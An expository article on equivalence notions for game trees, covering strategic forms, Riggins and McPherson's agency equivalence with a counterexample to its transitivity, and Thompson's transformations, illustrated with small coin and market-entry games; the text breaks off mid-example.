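# When are two game trees the same for the players? Equivalence notions and agency

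## Game trees, strategies and the question of sameness

In game theory, a game is any interaction in which the decisions of two or more parties jointly determine the result. Chess, auctions, price wars and committee votes are all games in this sense. A game tree is a diagram of a game that starts from a single point, branches wherever someone has a choice to make, and ends in the possible results. Most interactions can be drawn as several different trees, and an equivalence notion is a rule for deciding which trees count as the same game.

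Sometimes it is easy to see that two games are the same. In a game called 3-to-15, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to fifteen wins. If the numbers are arranged in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to fifteen, each claim becomes a mark on a tic-tac-toe board. In *Formal Game Grammar and Equivalence*, Riggins and McPherson (2021) therefore treat the two as one game with different user interfaces. It is harder to tell whether two trees are the same when they differ in who goes first, in what a player sees before moving, or in whether a decision takes one step or two, because any of these differences could change the game or only the way it is drawn.

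### One small tree

Ana and Ben have found a coin and agree on a procedure for deciding who keeps it. Ana can either ask for a toss, which gives each of them an even chance, or offer to guess. If she offers to guess, Ben hides the coin in his left or right hand without letting her see which, and she names a hand. If the coin is in that hand, she keeps it. Otherwise, Ben does.

```
Ana
├─ toss → chance
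│         ├─ 1/2 → Ana gets the coin
│         └─ 1/2 → Ben gets the coin
└─ guess → Ben
           ├─ hides it left → Ana*
           │                  ├─ "left"  → Ana gets the coin
           │                  └─ "right" → Ben gets the coin
           └─ hides it right → Ana*
                              ├─ "left"  → Ben gets the coin
                              └─ "right" → Ana gets the coin
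```

A node is a point where something remains to be settled, and each branch leaving it is a move. Each endpoint has an outcome. This tree has six endpoints but only two outcomes, because several routes lead to the same owner.

The node after "toss" is a chance move, where no player decides. Game theorists usually assign such nodes to a fictitious player, called chance or Nature, who picks among the branches with fixed probabilities. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) treats the dealer in a poker game this way. Riggins and McPherson prefer to write the randomness into the rules of the game and list as players only those who really choose.

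The two starred nodes form an information set, a group of nodes that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. Ana knows that Ben has hidden the coin but not where. The nodes in an information set must all offer the same moves because, as Slantchev (2009) explains in *Game Theory*, a player could not use an option that exists at only one of the nodes without knowing which node it was. When every information set contains a single node, the game has perfect information, as chess does.

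Two game trees can have the same branches but different information sets. Kuhn poker is played with three cards, and each player sees only their own. Farina considers a variant in which the dealer tells one player what the other holds. The nodes, moves and outcomes are the same and only the grouping of nodes into information sets differs, but few people would call the two the same game.

Most of the theory also assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. In Farina's formulation, a player must have made the same earlier moves on the way to every node in an information set. Ana satisfies this condition because both starred nodes follow her offer to guess.

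### From tree to table

A strategy is a plan that names a move at each of a player's information sets. Ana has two information sets, her opening node and the starred pair, with two moves at each, so she has four strategies. Ben has two. Once both have chosen a strategy, the outcome depends only on the toss. The strategic form, also called the normal form, is a table that gives the result of every combination of strategies.

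| Ana's strategy | Ben hides it left | Ben hides it right |
|---|---|---|
| toss (but would say "left") | even chance | even chance |
| toss (but would say "right") | even chance | even chance |
| guess, say "left" | Ana gets it | Ben gets it |
| guess, say "right" | Ben gets it | Ana gets it |

The top two strategies contain an instruction that Ana will never carry out, because asking for the toss rules out the situation it applies to. Game theorists keep such instructions partly in case a player makes a mistake. The instructions can also represent what other players expect Ana would have done.

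Merging strategies that always give the same results produces the reduced strategic form. Under Slantchev's test, two strategies can be merged if they give the same probabilities of outcomes whatever the other players do. Ana's two toss strategies meet this condition, so merging them reduces her four rows to three.

Slantchev also describes a more drastic reduction, which deletes any strategy that a player could imitate by randomising over the others. In a game Slantchev borrows from the economist Roger Myerson, merging cuts one player's strategies from six to four, and this further reduction leaves three. In the coin game, Ana has an even chance if she names a hand at random, whatever Ben does, and the toss gives her the same chance. The drastic reduction therefore removes the toss, and with it her opening decision. Whether that decision was a real part of the game is itself a question about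 sameness. The term "reduced strategic form" on its own covers only merging.

MathWorld's *Extensive Form Game* points to timing and information, which the tree records and the table omits. Information can still affect the number of strategies in the table. If Ana could see Ben's hands, she could plan a different answer for each hand and would have eight strategies, or five after merging. The entry example below shows that this effect can also disappear.

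The description so far leaves out what Ana and Ben want. A game's rules and outcomes, without the players' preferences, make up a game form. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, calls this a "game-frame" and defines it, for the strategic form, as a list of four items ⟨*I*, (*S*₁, …, *S*ₙ), *O*, *f*⟩: a set *I* of players, a set *Sᵢ* of strategies for each player *i*, a set *O* of outcomes, and a function *f* that assigns an outcome to every combination of strategies. If there are chance moves, as in the coin game, *f* must instead assign each combination a probability for every outcome.

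Bonanno's example comes from the television show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly pick "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that contestant gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything. Sarah has reason to steal if she cares only about her own winnings, but has reason to split if she is fair-minded and benevolent. The game form is the same in both cases, but Sarah's different preferences make them different games.

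Riggins and McPherson deliberately leave out preferences, which are mostly a distraction when comparing what players can do. *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni, 2019) also leaves out the outcome labels, so that only the tree and its information sets remain. The choice of how much to leave out affects whether two games count as the same.

### The distribution pair

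In *Extensive Games as Process Models*, the logician van Benthem (2002) asks "When are two games the same?" and begins with two small trees. Both have players A and E and outcomes p, q and r. In the tree where A moves first, A either ends the game at p or lets E choose between q and r.

```
A
├─ left → p
└─ right → E
           ├─ left → q
           └─ right → r
```

In the E-first tree, E moves first and thereby decides which choice A will face: between p and q, or between p and r.

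```
E
├─ left → A
│         ├─ left → p
│         └─ right → q
└─ right → A
          ├─ left → p
          └─ right → r
```

The name comes from the distributive law of logic, by which "p and (q or r)" is equivalent to "(p and q) or (p and r)". Logicians can turn a formula into a game in which A picks a side at every "and" while E picks a side at every "or". The two sides of the law then give the two trees.

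The A-first tree gives each player one node and two strategies.

| A-first tree | E: left | E: right |
|---|---|---|
| A: left | p | p |
| A: right | q | r |

In the E-first tree, A sees E's move before replying, so a strategy for A must specify a reply to E moving left and a reply to E moving right. A therefore has four strategies.

| E-first tree | E: left | E: right |
|---|---|---|
| A: left, left | p | p |
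| A: left, right | p | r |
| A: right, left | q | p |
| A: right, right | q | r |

No two rows or columns are alike in either table, so there are no duplicates to merge, and the reduced strategic forms still have four and eight cells. The top and bottom rows of the larger table reproduce the smaller one, so the tables differ only in the two middle rows, where A responds differently to each of E's two moves. For van Benthem, whether the trees are the same depends on the level of interest, because they differ in turns and moves but give the players the same powers, which are the sets of outcomes each player can force.

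### The entry pair

One firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself, and another, the entrant, decides whether to enter or stay out. The incumbent can either start a price war (fight) or share the market. In the observed-entry tree, the incumbent sees the entrant's choice and moves only if the entrant has entered.

```
Entrant
├─ stay out → monopoly
└─ enter → Incumbent
           ├─ fight → price war
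           └─ share → shared market
```

In the hidden-entry tree, the firms decide simultaneously. One firm's move still has to come first in the tree, so an information set represents simultaneity by having the incumbent commit to fighting or sharing without knowing whether anyone has entered. If nobody has, the commitment has no effect and the monopoly continues.

```
Entrant
├─ stay out → Incumbent*
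│             ├─ fight → monopoly
│             └─ share → monopoly
└─ enter → Incumbent*
           ├─ fight → price war
           └─ share → shared market
```

One table serves for both trees.

| Either tree | Incumbent: fight | Incumbent: share |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant: stay out | monopoly | monopoly |
| Entrant: enter | price war | shared market |

This table has no duplicate strategies either, so the reduced strategic forms are identical. In the distribution pair, seeing E's move gave player A extra strategies because A had a real choice after each of E's moves. The incumbent's choice matters only after entry, so seeing the other firm's move adds no strategies. It does change what the incumbent knows when choosing, which may matter once the firms have payoffs and can threaten each other.

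### Finer and coarser rules

An equivalence relation is a way of counting things as the same that meets three conditions: everything is the same as itself; if X is the same as Y, then Y is the same as X; and if X is the same as Y and Y is the same as Z, then X is the same as Z. The last condition separates sameness from similarity, because a long series of slight changes can turn chess into something nobody would call chess, even though each version closely resembles the one before. Riggins and McPherson want both a measure of distance between games and an equivalence relation that puts equivalent games at distance zero.

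An equivalence relation sorts games into classes, and two games count as the same if they are in the same class. One relation is finer than another, and the other coarser, if it separates every pair of games the other separates and at least one more. The finest possible relation, which equates each tree only with itself, and the coarsest, which puts all games into one class, are not much use.

Van Benthem illustrates the steps in between with two machines. The first performs step *a* and can then do either *b* or *c*. The second can perform *a* in two ways, one leading only to *b* and the other only to *c*. Both machines have the same complete runs, *a* then *b* and *a* then *c*, but they differ in the options still open after *a*. Comparing open options gives a finer relation than comparing runs, and it requires a richer language that can describe choices along the way as well as finished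 runs.

Not all equivalence relations can be ordered from fine to coarse. "Same number of endpoints" and "same reduced strategic form" are one example. The two entry trees have the same reduced strategic form, but one has three endpoints and the other has four. The hidden-entry tree and the E-first tree both have four endpoints but different reduced strategic forms. Each rule separates a pair that the other equates, so neither is finer.

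A result proved for one game carries over to more games under a coarse rule than under a fine one, but only if it concerns features that all those games share. Renaming the moves, for instance, preserves a game's length, but translating the game into a table may not.

### Four meanings of agency

Whether an equivalence preserves the players' agency depends on what "agency" means. The word has at least four meanings here, and each suggests its own equivalence.

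Agency can mean having a choice to make between alternatives that have different consequences. Riggins and McPherson use this idea when they treat games as equivalent if they give players "the same sorts of meaningful choices" with similar consequences. Battigalli and colleagues adopt a modest version by defining a player as active at a node only if at least two moves are available there. An equivalence notion based on this view would compare the sets of options players face during play and ignore those that offer no genuine choice.

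A player with many options may still have little control over the outcome. Control depends on what a player can guarantee, whatever the others do. By stealing, Sarah can guarantee that Steven goes home with nothing, but no choice of hers guarantees that she wins anything. Someone who cares about control would compare what each player can guarantee in two games, and could ignore the number and order of the moves required.

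Control may also require knowledge. Wherever Ben has hidden the coin, one of Ana's two answers will win it, but she doesn't know which, so none of her strategies guarantees a win. Van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist respect this limit in *A New Game Equivalence, its Logic and Algebra* by admitting only strategies that prescribe the same move throughout an information set. A stricter reading would also require players to know what effect their move will have when they make it. The incumbent in the hidden-entry tree, for example, chooses to fight without knowing whether there is anyone to fight. An equivalence based on the stricter reading would have to compare what players know as well as what they can guarantee, and the two readings could lead to different rules.

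Finally, agency can mean making a causal difference, in the sense that the result would have been different if the player had acted differently. A player can make such a difference without having control. If Ben hid the coin in his left hand and Ana said "left", her answer made the difference between winning and losing, although she was only guessing. If Steven steals, Sarah's pick changes his winnings by $100,000 but doesn't affect her own. So a player's causal contribution depends on what the others actually do, whereas a guarantee holds whatever they do.

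Riggins and McPherson's formalism reflects part of this idea. It separates a player's decision from the resulting change in the state of the game, and it computes that change from all the players' decisions together, with chance added where the rules call for it. The corresponding equivalence would count two trees as the same if changing one player's choice, with everything else held fixed, had the same effects in both. Such a test must specify what to hold fixed. When the incumbent can see the entrant's move, the test could hold fixed either the incumbent's actual move or its plan for responding. If the entrant stayed out, the incumbent made no move, so only its plan can be held fixed.

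## Pruning the tree to its meaningful choices: agency equivalence

We can compare two games by deleting from both trees every choice that makes no difference, then checking whether the remaining trees match. Riggins and McPherson (2019) defined a notion of equivalence based on this idea in *Tools for Mathematical Ludology* and named it agency equivalence. They revised some of the definitions in a later conference paper, *Formal Game Grammar and Equivalence*.

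Riggins and McPherson are more interested in game design than in optimal play. They want to know, for example, how similar two games are and whether people's behaviour in one predicts their behaviour in the other. Counting the branches of a game tree would not help much, because a game can have many branches and still consist largely of what the designer Raph Koster calls "meaningless choices" in *Depth and design* (2026).

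### Rules without preferences or secrets

Riggins and McPherson describe a game in four layers. The lowest, the game system, contains only the rules, which specify the players, the possible states of the game, the actions available to each player and the results of those actions. The second layer adds what the game reveals to each player, the third adds the user interface, and the fourth is a physical set or software. Ordinary chess and blindfold chess, in which the players call out their moves and have to remember the position, share a game system and differ only in the higher layers.

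Riggins and McPherson leave preferences out of all four and put them in a separate model of each player, along with skill, memory and grudges against other players, so that a game stays the same when different people play it.

Agency equivalence compares game systems, so it leaves out both preferences and hidden information. Riggins and McPherson argue that the rules are worth studying on their own, and that descriptions of who knows what can become very complicated. For example, one player may be unsure whether another knows which game they are playing.

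A game system has nine parts. The table shows them for a version of tic-tac-toe in which a coin toss decides who starts.

| Part | In tic-tac-toe with a random start |
|---|---|
| Players *P* | X and O |
| Tracks *T*, whose values together make up the state | one for each of the nine squares and one for the turn |
| Initial states *S*₀ | an empty board, with the turn still open |
| Decisions *D* | "flip", or a claim to one of the nine squares |
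| Actions *A*, which change the state | "X first", "O first", marking a square, passing the turn |
| Consequence function *C* | which actions follow from the players' decisions, and with what probability |
| Legality function *L* | who may make which decision in which state |
| Outcomes *O* | X wins, O wins, draw |
| Outcome function Ω | which outcome goes with each final state |

The consequence function separates what players decide from what then happens. Its inputs are the current state *s* and one decision from each player, with a null decision for anyone who has nothing to decide. Its output is a list of actions with their probabilities. At the start of this version of tic-tac-toe, each player has only one legal decision, "flip", and the consequences are

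*C*((flip, flip), *s*) = {(½, X first), (½, O first)}.

Neither player controls which of the two actions follows. Later on, X's decision to claim a square always puts a mark there, so the distinction between decision and action makes no difference. It matters only where chance intervenes or several players decide at once.

A procedure turns these rules into a tree. It starts from an initial state and draws one edge for every legal combination of decisions. If the consequence is certain, the edge leads to the next state. Otherwise, it leads to a chance node with one branch for each possible action. The procedure repeats these steps at every new state. When it reaches a state in which nobody has a legal decision, it attaches an outcome.

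Where only one player can decide, the result looks like an ordinary game tree. Where several players can decide, they all do so at the same node, and a table called the decision matrix gives the edge for each combination of decisions. For example, one round of rock-paper-scissors is a single node with a 3 × 3 decision matrix and nine edges. Riggins and McPherson avoid the usual representation with information sets because it is ambiguous and experiments suggest that people may not treat hidden earlier moves the same way as simultaneous ones.

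### Matching trees up to their labels

Pruning is useful only with a test for whether two trees match. The test that Riggins and McPherson use, equivalence up to relabelling, requires a one-to-one correspondence *f* between the nodes and edges of the two trees that preserves their shape. It also has to meet three conditions:

- Corresponding chance edges have equal probabilities.
- Corresponding nodes have matching decision matrices, which means that renaming the players and their decisions turns one matrix into the other.
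- Outcomes are "similarly distinct": two endpoints share an outcome in one tree exactly when their counterparts share one in the other.

Decisions can be renamed separately at each node, but each player must keep the same counterpart throughout the tree. If Ana corresponds to X at one node, she corresponds to X at every node.

Tic-tac-toe and 3-to-15 pass this test without any pruning. Both games give the first player nine moves, the second player eight, and so on, so only the endings need checking. Exactly eight sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 add up to fifteen, and they are the rows, columns and diagonals of the magic square:

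```
2  7  6
9  5  1
4  3  8
```

Three in a row and a total of fifteen therefore occur at the same points in the two trees. Subtracting five from every number gives another version, where players claim numbers from −4 to 4 and need a total of zero. Riggins and McPherson point out that the two descriptions of the game suggest different extensions. One can enlarge the board to four by four, or extend the numbers to run from −5 to 5, but the extended numbers have no clear counterpart on a grid.

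The test does not depend on whether an outcome is good or bad for the players. In misère tic-tac-toe, whoever completes a line loses. Its tree is the ordinary game's tree with "X wins" and "O wins" exchanged, so the two count as the same game even though players would aim for opposite outcomes. Riggins and McPherson accept this because in their scheme the value of an outcome is part of the player model.

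The consequences go beyond misère play. *Golden Balls* has four combinations of choices and four different results, so reshuffling the prizes in any way produces an equivalent game, including one in which Sarah gets the whole jackpot if both contestants steal. Anyone who finds this too permissive can use Riggins and McPherson's stricter relation, in which the players and outcomes keep their names.

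In 2019, Riggins and McPherson required only a one-to-one map between the two trees' sets of outcomes, which exists whenever the trees have the same number of different outcomes. Suppose Ben picks heads or tails, and Ana sees his pick before making her own. In one game Ana wins if the picks match, and in another she wins if Ben picked heads. Both trees have the same shape and two outcomes, so they count as equivalent under the 2019 wording, although Ana controls the result in the first game and Ben controls it in the second. This was presumably a slip, and the later paper corrects it by requiring corresponding endpoints to have corresponding outcomes.

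### Four kinds of pruning

Two game systems are agency equivalent if you can make their trees identical up to relabelling by applying four kinds of pruning, in any order and as often as necessary.

A bookkeeping subtree is a stretch of the tree in which every state offers only one decision. If the stretch doesn't involve chance, pruning replaces it with the state in which it ends. Riggins and McPherson imagine a version of tic-tac-toe in which players must declare the end of their turn after each mark. Pruning removes the declarations and leaves the ordinary game. Ordinary tic-tac-toe also has some bookkeeping, because the player who fills the ninth square has no other square to choose. If the stretch includes chance, pruning multiplies the probabilities along each path and attaches all the end states to one chance node. For example, two compulsory coin tosses in a row become one chance node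 with four branches, each with probability ¼.

A single-player subtree is a part of the game tree in which one player makes several decisions in a row with no chance event in between. Pruning replaces it with a single decision that has one option for each path through it. In chess, a player whose pawn reaches the last row exchanges it for a queen, rook, bishop or knight. One set of rules might treat this as a pawn move followed by a choice of piece, and another as four different moves, but after pruning both give four moves. The definition excludes chance events because a player who rolls a die between two decisions can adapt the later one to the roll.

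A subtree is symmetry-redundant if it has a sibling, another subtree branching off at the same point, that is the same up to relabelling and has identical outcomes. The pruning deletes one of the two and adds its label to the edge leading to the other, or its probability if the edges are chance edges.

Tic-tac-toe has nine opening moves, but rotating the board turns any corner into any other corner and any side into any other side, so pruning leaves three: centre, corner and side. Pruning also reduces the second player's eight possible replies to two after a centre opening and to five after a corner or side opening. Riggins and McPherson would treat a version that bans openings in three of the corners and three of the sides as the same game, which assumes that mirror-image options add nothing to a player's agency.

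A decision matrix redundancy occurs when two of a player's decisions lead along the same edges whatever the other players do. These decisions appear in the matrix as identical rows or columns, and the pruning deletes all but one. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth sign, "stone", that won, lost and tied exactly as rock does, this pruning would remove it. A newly drawn tree has a separate edge for every combination of decisions, so identical rows or columns appear only after the symmetry pruning has put several combinations on the same edge.

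For symmetry pruning, the later paper also requires the siblings to have identical players. Without this condition, pruning can remove real choices. Suppose Ana can either decide herself who gets the coin or leave the decision to Ben.

```
Ana
├─ decide herself → Ana
│                   ├─ keep it      → Ana gets the coin
│                   └─ give it away → Ben gets the coin
└─ leave it to Ben → Ben
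                     ├─ give it away → Ana gets the coin
                     └─ keep it      → Ben gets the coin
```

The two subtrees have identical outcomes, and swapping the players' names turns one into the other. One of them is therefore redundant under the 2019 preprint's definition, and removing it also removes Ana's opening decision, leaving a game in which one person picks the owner. Under the later paper's definition, both subtrees stay and only Ana's two consecutive decisions merge, which gives her three options: keep the coin, give it away or let Ben decide.

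### When the order of pruning matters

Riggins and McPherson allow the prunings in any order, but neither of their papers proves that every order ends with the same tree. Without such a proof, agency equivalence might not be an equivalence relation. Suppose pruning can turn games X and Y into the same tree P, and games Y and Z into the same tree Q. Then X is equivalent to Y, and Y is equivalent to Z. For X to be equivalent to Z as well, further pruning should be able to turn P and Q into the same tree. Since P and Q both come from Y, this would follow if any two results of pruning the same tree could be pruned further into a common tree.

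Mathematicians call this property confluence. In 1942, Max Newman published a lemma that makes it easier to prove for any process that must eventually stop. Such a process is confluent if, whenever two different steps are possible, their results can still reach a common result. Campbell (2026), in *Undecidability of Confluence for Binary Length-Reducing Cycle Rewriting*, also gives a short proof that a process that always stops is confluent exactly when every starting point has a unique end result.

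For game trees, "the same result" should mean a match up to relabelling. Christiansen and Kirkeby (2016), in *On Proving Confluence Modulo Equivalence for Constraint Handling Rules*, describe Gérard Huet's version of the lemma, which covers this case. It also requires that if two trees match and a pruning changes one of them, the two can still reach matching results.

Pruning a finite tree always stops. Every pruning that changes the tree removes either nodes or, if the nodes stay the same, a duplicate decision, and neither can go on forever. Checking the single steps takes more work, because the four kinds of pruning can be paired in ten ways, including pairs of the same kind. For ordinary algebraic expressions, a computer can do this check by going through a finite list of overlaps between rules, but Campbell notes that for graphs such lists give only sufficient conditions. The symmetry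 pruning compares whole subtrees of any size, so a proof would have to handle each combination in general terms.

At least one combination fails. Suppose Ana can either call for a toss, in which case Ben has to flip the coin, or decide herself who gets it.

```
Ana
├─ toss → Ben
│         └─ flip → chance
│                   ├─ 1/2 → Ana gets the coin
│                   └─ 1/2 → Ben gets the coin
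└─ decide → Ana
            ├─ keep → Ana gets the coin
            └─ give → Ben gets the coin
```

If the single-player pruning comes first, Ana's two decisions merge into one with three options. The bookkeeping pruning then replaces Ben's compulsory flip with a chance node, and the result is a tree with a single decision:

```
Ana
├─ toss → chance
│         ├─ 1/2 → Ana gets the coin
│         └─ 1/2 → Ben gets the coin
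├─ decide, keep → Ana gets the coin
└─ decide, give → Ben gets the coin
```

If the bookkeeping pruning comes first, the chance node ends up directly below Ana's opening decision. A single-player subtree may not contain a chance node, so her decisions can no longer merge, and none of the other prunings applies:

```
Ana
├─ toss → chance
│         ├─ 1/2 → Ana gets the coin
│         └─ 1/2 → Ben gets the coin
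└─ decide → Ana
            ├─ keep → Ana gets the coin
            └─ give → Ben gets the coin
```

The original tree is agency equivalent to each of these results, but the results are not agency equivalent to each other, because they have different shapes and neither can be pruned further. Agency equivalence as written is therefore not transitive. A looser reading might allow the single-player pruning to skip the branch that leads to the toss, but the rule would then also remove "toss" from Ana's legal decisions.

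The simplest repair is probably to let a single-player subtree end at a chance node. Both orders would then produce the tree with three options, although the other combinations would still need checking. Alternatively, two trees could count as equivalent whenever a chain of prunings and reversed prunings connects them. This relation is transitive by construction but harder to use. A mismatch between two fully pruned trees would no longer prove that the games were different, because some longer chain might still connect them.

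Other notions of sameness come with the proof of transitivity that is missing here. *Quantum combinatorial games* (2026) uses bisimulation, a step-by-step matching of the moves in two games, to show that a game and a rewritten version of it play alike. It proves in a separate lemma that bisimulation is transitive.

### From sameness to similarity

An equivalence notion can only give a yes or a no. The discrete metric, which *Mind the gap* (2026) describes for combinatorial games, turns this into a crude distance that is 0 if two games are the same and 1 if they are not. Riggins and McPherson propose a more gradual score. Someone who knows both games supplies a map ψ from the states of one to the states of the other. A computer then samples states *s*, draws part of the tree from *s* and part of the tree from ψ(*s*), prunes both parts, and records 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The similarity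 score is the average.

The method is meant to work for games whose full trees are too large to draw and compare, and to ignore cosmetic differences between rulebooks. Riggins and McPherson contrast it with a plan by the Digital Ludeme Project, a computational study of traditional games, to count the edits that turn one rule description into another. Under that plan, two descriptions of the same game could be some distance apart. Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues later used Ludii, the project's game-playing software, to compare games by the general concepts they share instead (*Measuring Board Game Distance*, 2023). They tried two measures of distance and stressed how subjective such measures are.

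Riggins and McPherson do not test their score on any pair of games, and they leave several problems open. Sampling can pick states that legal play never reaches. In the description of tic-tac-toe above, ten tracks with three values each allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states, of which fewer than a fifth can occur in a legal game. Two games that differ only in impossible positions could therefore score below 1. It is also unclear how large a sample a complex game would need. Finally, a bad choice of the map ψ could make a game score below 1 when compared with itself.

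Partial trees can also match even if the games differ later on. The same problem affects games that might never end. If two people play rock-paper-scissors until someone wins, they could tie forever, so the tree is infinite, and agency equivalence is defined only for finite trees. Riggins and McPherson suggest cutting infinite trees off at a certain depth, but a match down to that depth does not show that the whole games are equivalent.

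### Hidden moves and the two running pairs

The absence of information sets is a more serious limit. Riggins and McPherson describe a game in which one player picks a number from one to five and another tries to guess it. Their rules treat this as two sequential moves, and the information layer hides the number. They acknowledge that the game is interesting only if the number stays hidden, but agency equivalence ignores the information layer.

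Pruning reduces the guessing game to a single decision, in which the guesser chooses whether to win. Whatever the number is, the guesser has one winning decision and four losing ones, which pruning reduces to "win" and "lose". The five subtrees are then identical, so the choice of a number disappears too. If the rules had both players name a number simultaneously, the tree would be a single node with a 5 × 5 decision matrix and wins along the diagonal. No two rows or columns would be the same, so both players would keep all five options.

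Riggins and McPherson sketch how a fuller theory could include information. Each track could have a marker for every player who can see it, and a player who does not know all the rules could face a range of possible games. They do not extend agency equivalence to these cases.

Agency equivalence treats the observed-entry and hidden-entry games as different. No pruning applies to the observed-entry tree, in which the entrant decides first and the incumbent responds only to entry. The hidden-entry game has a single node, where both firms decide simultaneously. Staying out leads to the monopoly whether the incumbent fights or shares, so pruning merges the two edges for staying out. Both firms keep their choices, because the two rows of the decision matrix still differ, as do the two columns. The pruned trees are therefore different, since one has two decisions in sequence and the other has a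 joint decision.

That verdict depends on describing hidden entry as simultaneous. If the rules put the entrant's move first and the information layer concealed it, the incumbent's decision after "stay out" would have no effect. Pruning would remove that decision and leave exactly the observed-entry tree. The definition can therefore capture what the incumbent doesn't know only if the rules express it through a simultaneous node.

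The distribution pair has no hidden moves, so this difficulty does not arise. In the A-first tree, each player has one decision between two different results, so nothing is redundant. In the E-first tree, A chooses between p and q after one of E's moves and between p and r after the other. These two subtrees have the same shape, but symmetry pruning does not apply because it requires identical outcomes, and q and r differ. Neither tree can be pruned, and the A-first tree has three endpoints while the E-first tree has four, so they are different games.

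However, the A-first tree matches the observed-entry tree. In both, one player can either end the game or give the other player a choice between two further outcomes. Renaming the players, moves and outcomes turns van Benthem's logical example into the example of the two firms, and the two examples are the same game under agency equivalence.

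## The strategic form is enough: Thompson's transformations

Agency equivalence distinguishes the two entry games because the firms decide in sequence in one and jointly in the other. An older rule treats them as the same game because it compares only their reduced strategic forms. Under this rule, order, timing and information matter only if they change the reduced strategic form.

### Plans made in advance

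In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described how to turn a game tree into a table of strategies, and held that the table loses nothing important about the structure of the game. The argument for this view starts from the idea that strategies are "books of instructions", as Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) call them in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*. Each instruction can depend on what the player will know when it applies. A player can therefore write down in advance whatever they would decide on the spot, so waiting brings no advantage.

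Suppose the two firms in the entry example each send written instructions to a lawyer, who carries them out and reports the result. In the observed-entry game, the incumbent writes what to do if the entrant comes in. In the hidden-entry game, the incumbent writes "fight" or "share", which has an effect only if the entrant comes in. The lawyer could receive the same two letters in either game, and they would lead to the same result. It is hard to see why a rational incumbent would write different letters for the two games.

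The argument assumes that players carry out their plans. Critics reject this assumption because a plan may include a threat that the player would not want to carry out when the time came.

Early work on the subject came from the RAND Corporation. In *A Simplification of Games in Extensive Form*, Krentel, McKinsey and Quine (1951) studied when two patterns of information are equivalent, with military applications in mind. In *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*, Thompson (1952) found four simple, reversible transformations that are enough to turn any game into any equivalent one.

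### Interchanging and coalescing moves

Interchange applies when one player moves directly after another without learning what the other did. In the coin game, Ben hides the coin and Ana then names a hand.

```
Ben
├─ hides it left → Ana*
│                  ├─ "left"  → Ana gets the coin
│                  └─ "right" → Ben gets the coin
└─ hides it right → Ana*
                    ├─ "left"  → Ben gets the coin
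                    └─ "right" → Ana gets the coin
```

Ana could instead write her guess on a folded piece of paper before Ben hides the coin.

```
Ana
├─ writes "left" → Ben*
│                  ├─ hides it left  → Ana gets the coin
│                  └─ hides it right → Ben gets the coin
└─ writes "right" → Ben*
                    ├─ hides it left  → Ben gets the coin
                    └─ hides it right → Ana gets the coin
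```

Each player still has two strategies, and each combination gives the same result as before. Battigalli and colleagues point out that the players might still see a difference, since only the first mover has to worry about being spied on. Ana could peek at Ben's hands if he moves first, and Ben could peek at Ana's paper if she does. A defender of interchange can reply that if peeking is possible, it belongs in the tree as a move, and the two versions would then have different tables.

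Coalescing merges consecutive moves of one player into a single move. For example, a firm's decision whether to enter a market and its next decision about what size of shop to open become one choice.

```
Entrant
├─ stay out → no competition
└─ enter → Entrant
           ├─ small shop → mild competition
           └─ large shop → fierce competition
```

After coalescing, the firm chooses among three options.

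```
Entrant
├─ stay out → no competition
├─ enter with a small shop → mild competition
└─ enter with a large shop → fierce competition
```

The original tree gives the firm four strategies, but two of them keep it out of the market and differ only in the shop it would have opened. Merging these two leaves three strategies, as in the coalesced tree. The rationale is that the firm must work out which shop it would open before it can judge whether entry is worthwhile, so it has to compare all three results at the start.

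Coalescing requires that the player learn nothing between the two moves. Formally, the information set for the later move must contain exactly the nodes that the earlier move leads to from its own information set. Coalescing resembles the single-player pruning in agency equivalence, but it also works in trees with hidden information. If one person makes all the decisions, forgets nothing and faces no chance moves, coalescing reduces the whole tree to one choice. With more players, some methods of predicting rational play give different answers before and after coalescing.

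### From observed entry to hidden entry

A move is superfluous if all its options lead to continuations with the same shape and the same outcomes, and nobody who moves later can tell which option the player picked. The transformation adds or removes such a move, and it converts observed entry into hidden entry.

In the observed-entry tree, the game ends as soon as the entrant stays out. The first step is to give the incumbent a move at that point, with both options leading to the monopoly.

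```
Entrant
├─ stay out → Incumbent
│             ├─ fight → monopoly
│             └─ share → monopoly
└─ enter → Incumbent
           ├─ fight → price war
           └─ share → shared market
```

The incumbent still sees what the entrant did, so it now has four strategies, each with one reply to staying out and one to entry. Its reply to staying out never affects the result, so the four strategies merge into the original two.

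Next, we put the incumbent's two nodes into one information set. The transformation allows this because an added move may join an existing information set that offers the same options. (Strictly speaking, we remove the move just added and add it again in the shared set.) The incumbent no longer knows whether the entrant has come in, but it can choose as if entry had happened, since its choice matters only then. The result is the hidden-entry tree.

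Finally, since the incumbent moves without seeing the entrant's choice, interchange can put the incumbent first.

```
Incumbent
├─ fight → Entrant*
│          ├─ stay out → monopoly
│          └─ enter    → price war
└─ share → Entrant*
           ├─ stay out → monopoly
           └─ enter    → shared market
```

These trees all have the same reduced strategic form. On the classical view, an incumbent that waits to see whether a rival enters is in the same position as one that has to choose its response beforehand and in secret. None of the steps depends on the firms' payoffs.

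A move can fail the condition that nobody can later tell which option the player picked, even if it has no effect on anyone else's options. Suppose Ana presses a red or a green button, neither connected to anything, and Ben sees which one she pressed before he chooses between x and y. Ana's move isn't superfluous in this sense, because Ben's two nodes lie in different information sets. Ben has four strategies, including "x after red, y after green", and against that one Ana's choice of button determines the outcome. Without the buttons, Ben has two strategies and Ana has nothing to decide, so the reduced strategic forms differ. If Ben couldn't see which button Ana pressed, the transformation would remove her move.

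### Inflation and deflation

The remaining transformation changes only what players know about their own earlier moves. For example, Ana hides a key in her desk or her cupboard, and later opens one of the two to get it back.

```
Ana
├─ hides it in the desk → Ana
│                         ├─ opens the desk     → finds the key
│                         └─ opens the cupboard → finds nothing
└─ hides it in the cupboard → Ana
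                              ├─ opens the desk     → finds nothing
                              └─ opens the cupboard → finds the key
```

Deflation puts the two later nodes into one information set.

```
Ana
├─ hides it in the desk → Ana*
│                         ├─ opens the desk     → finds the key
│                         └─ opens the cupboard → finds nothing
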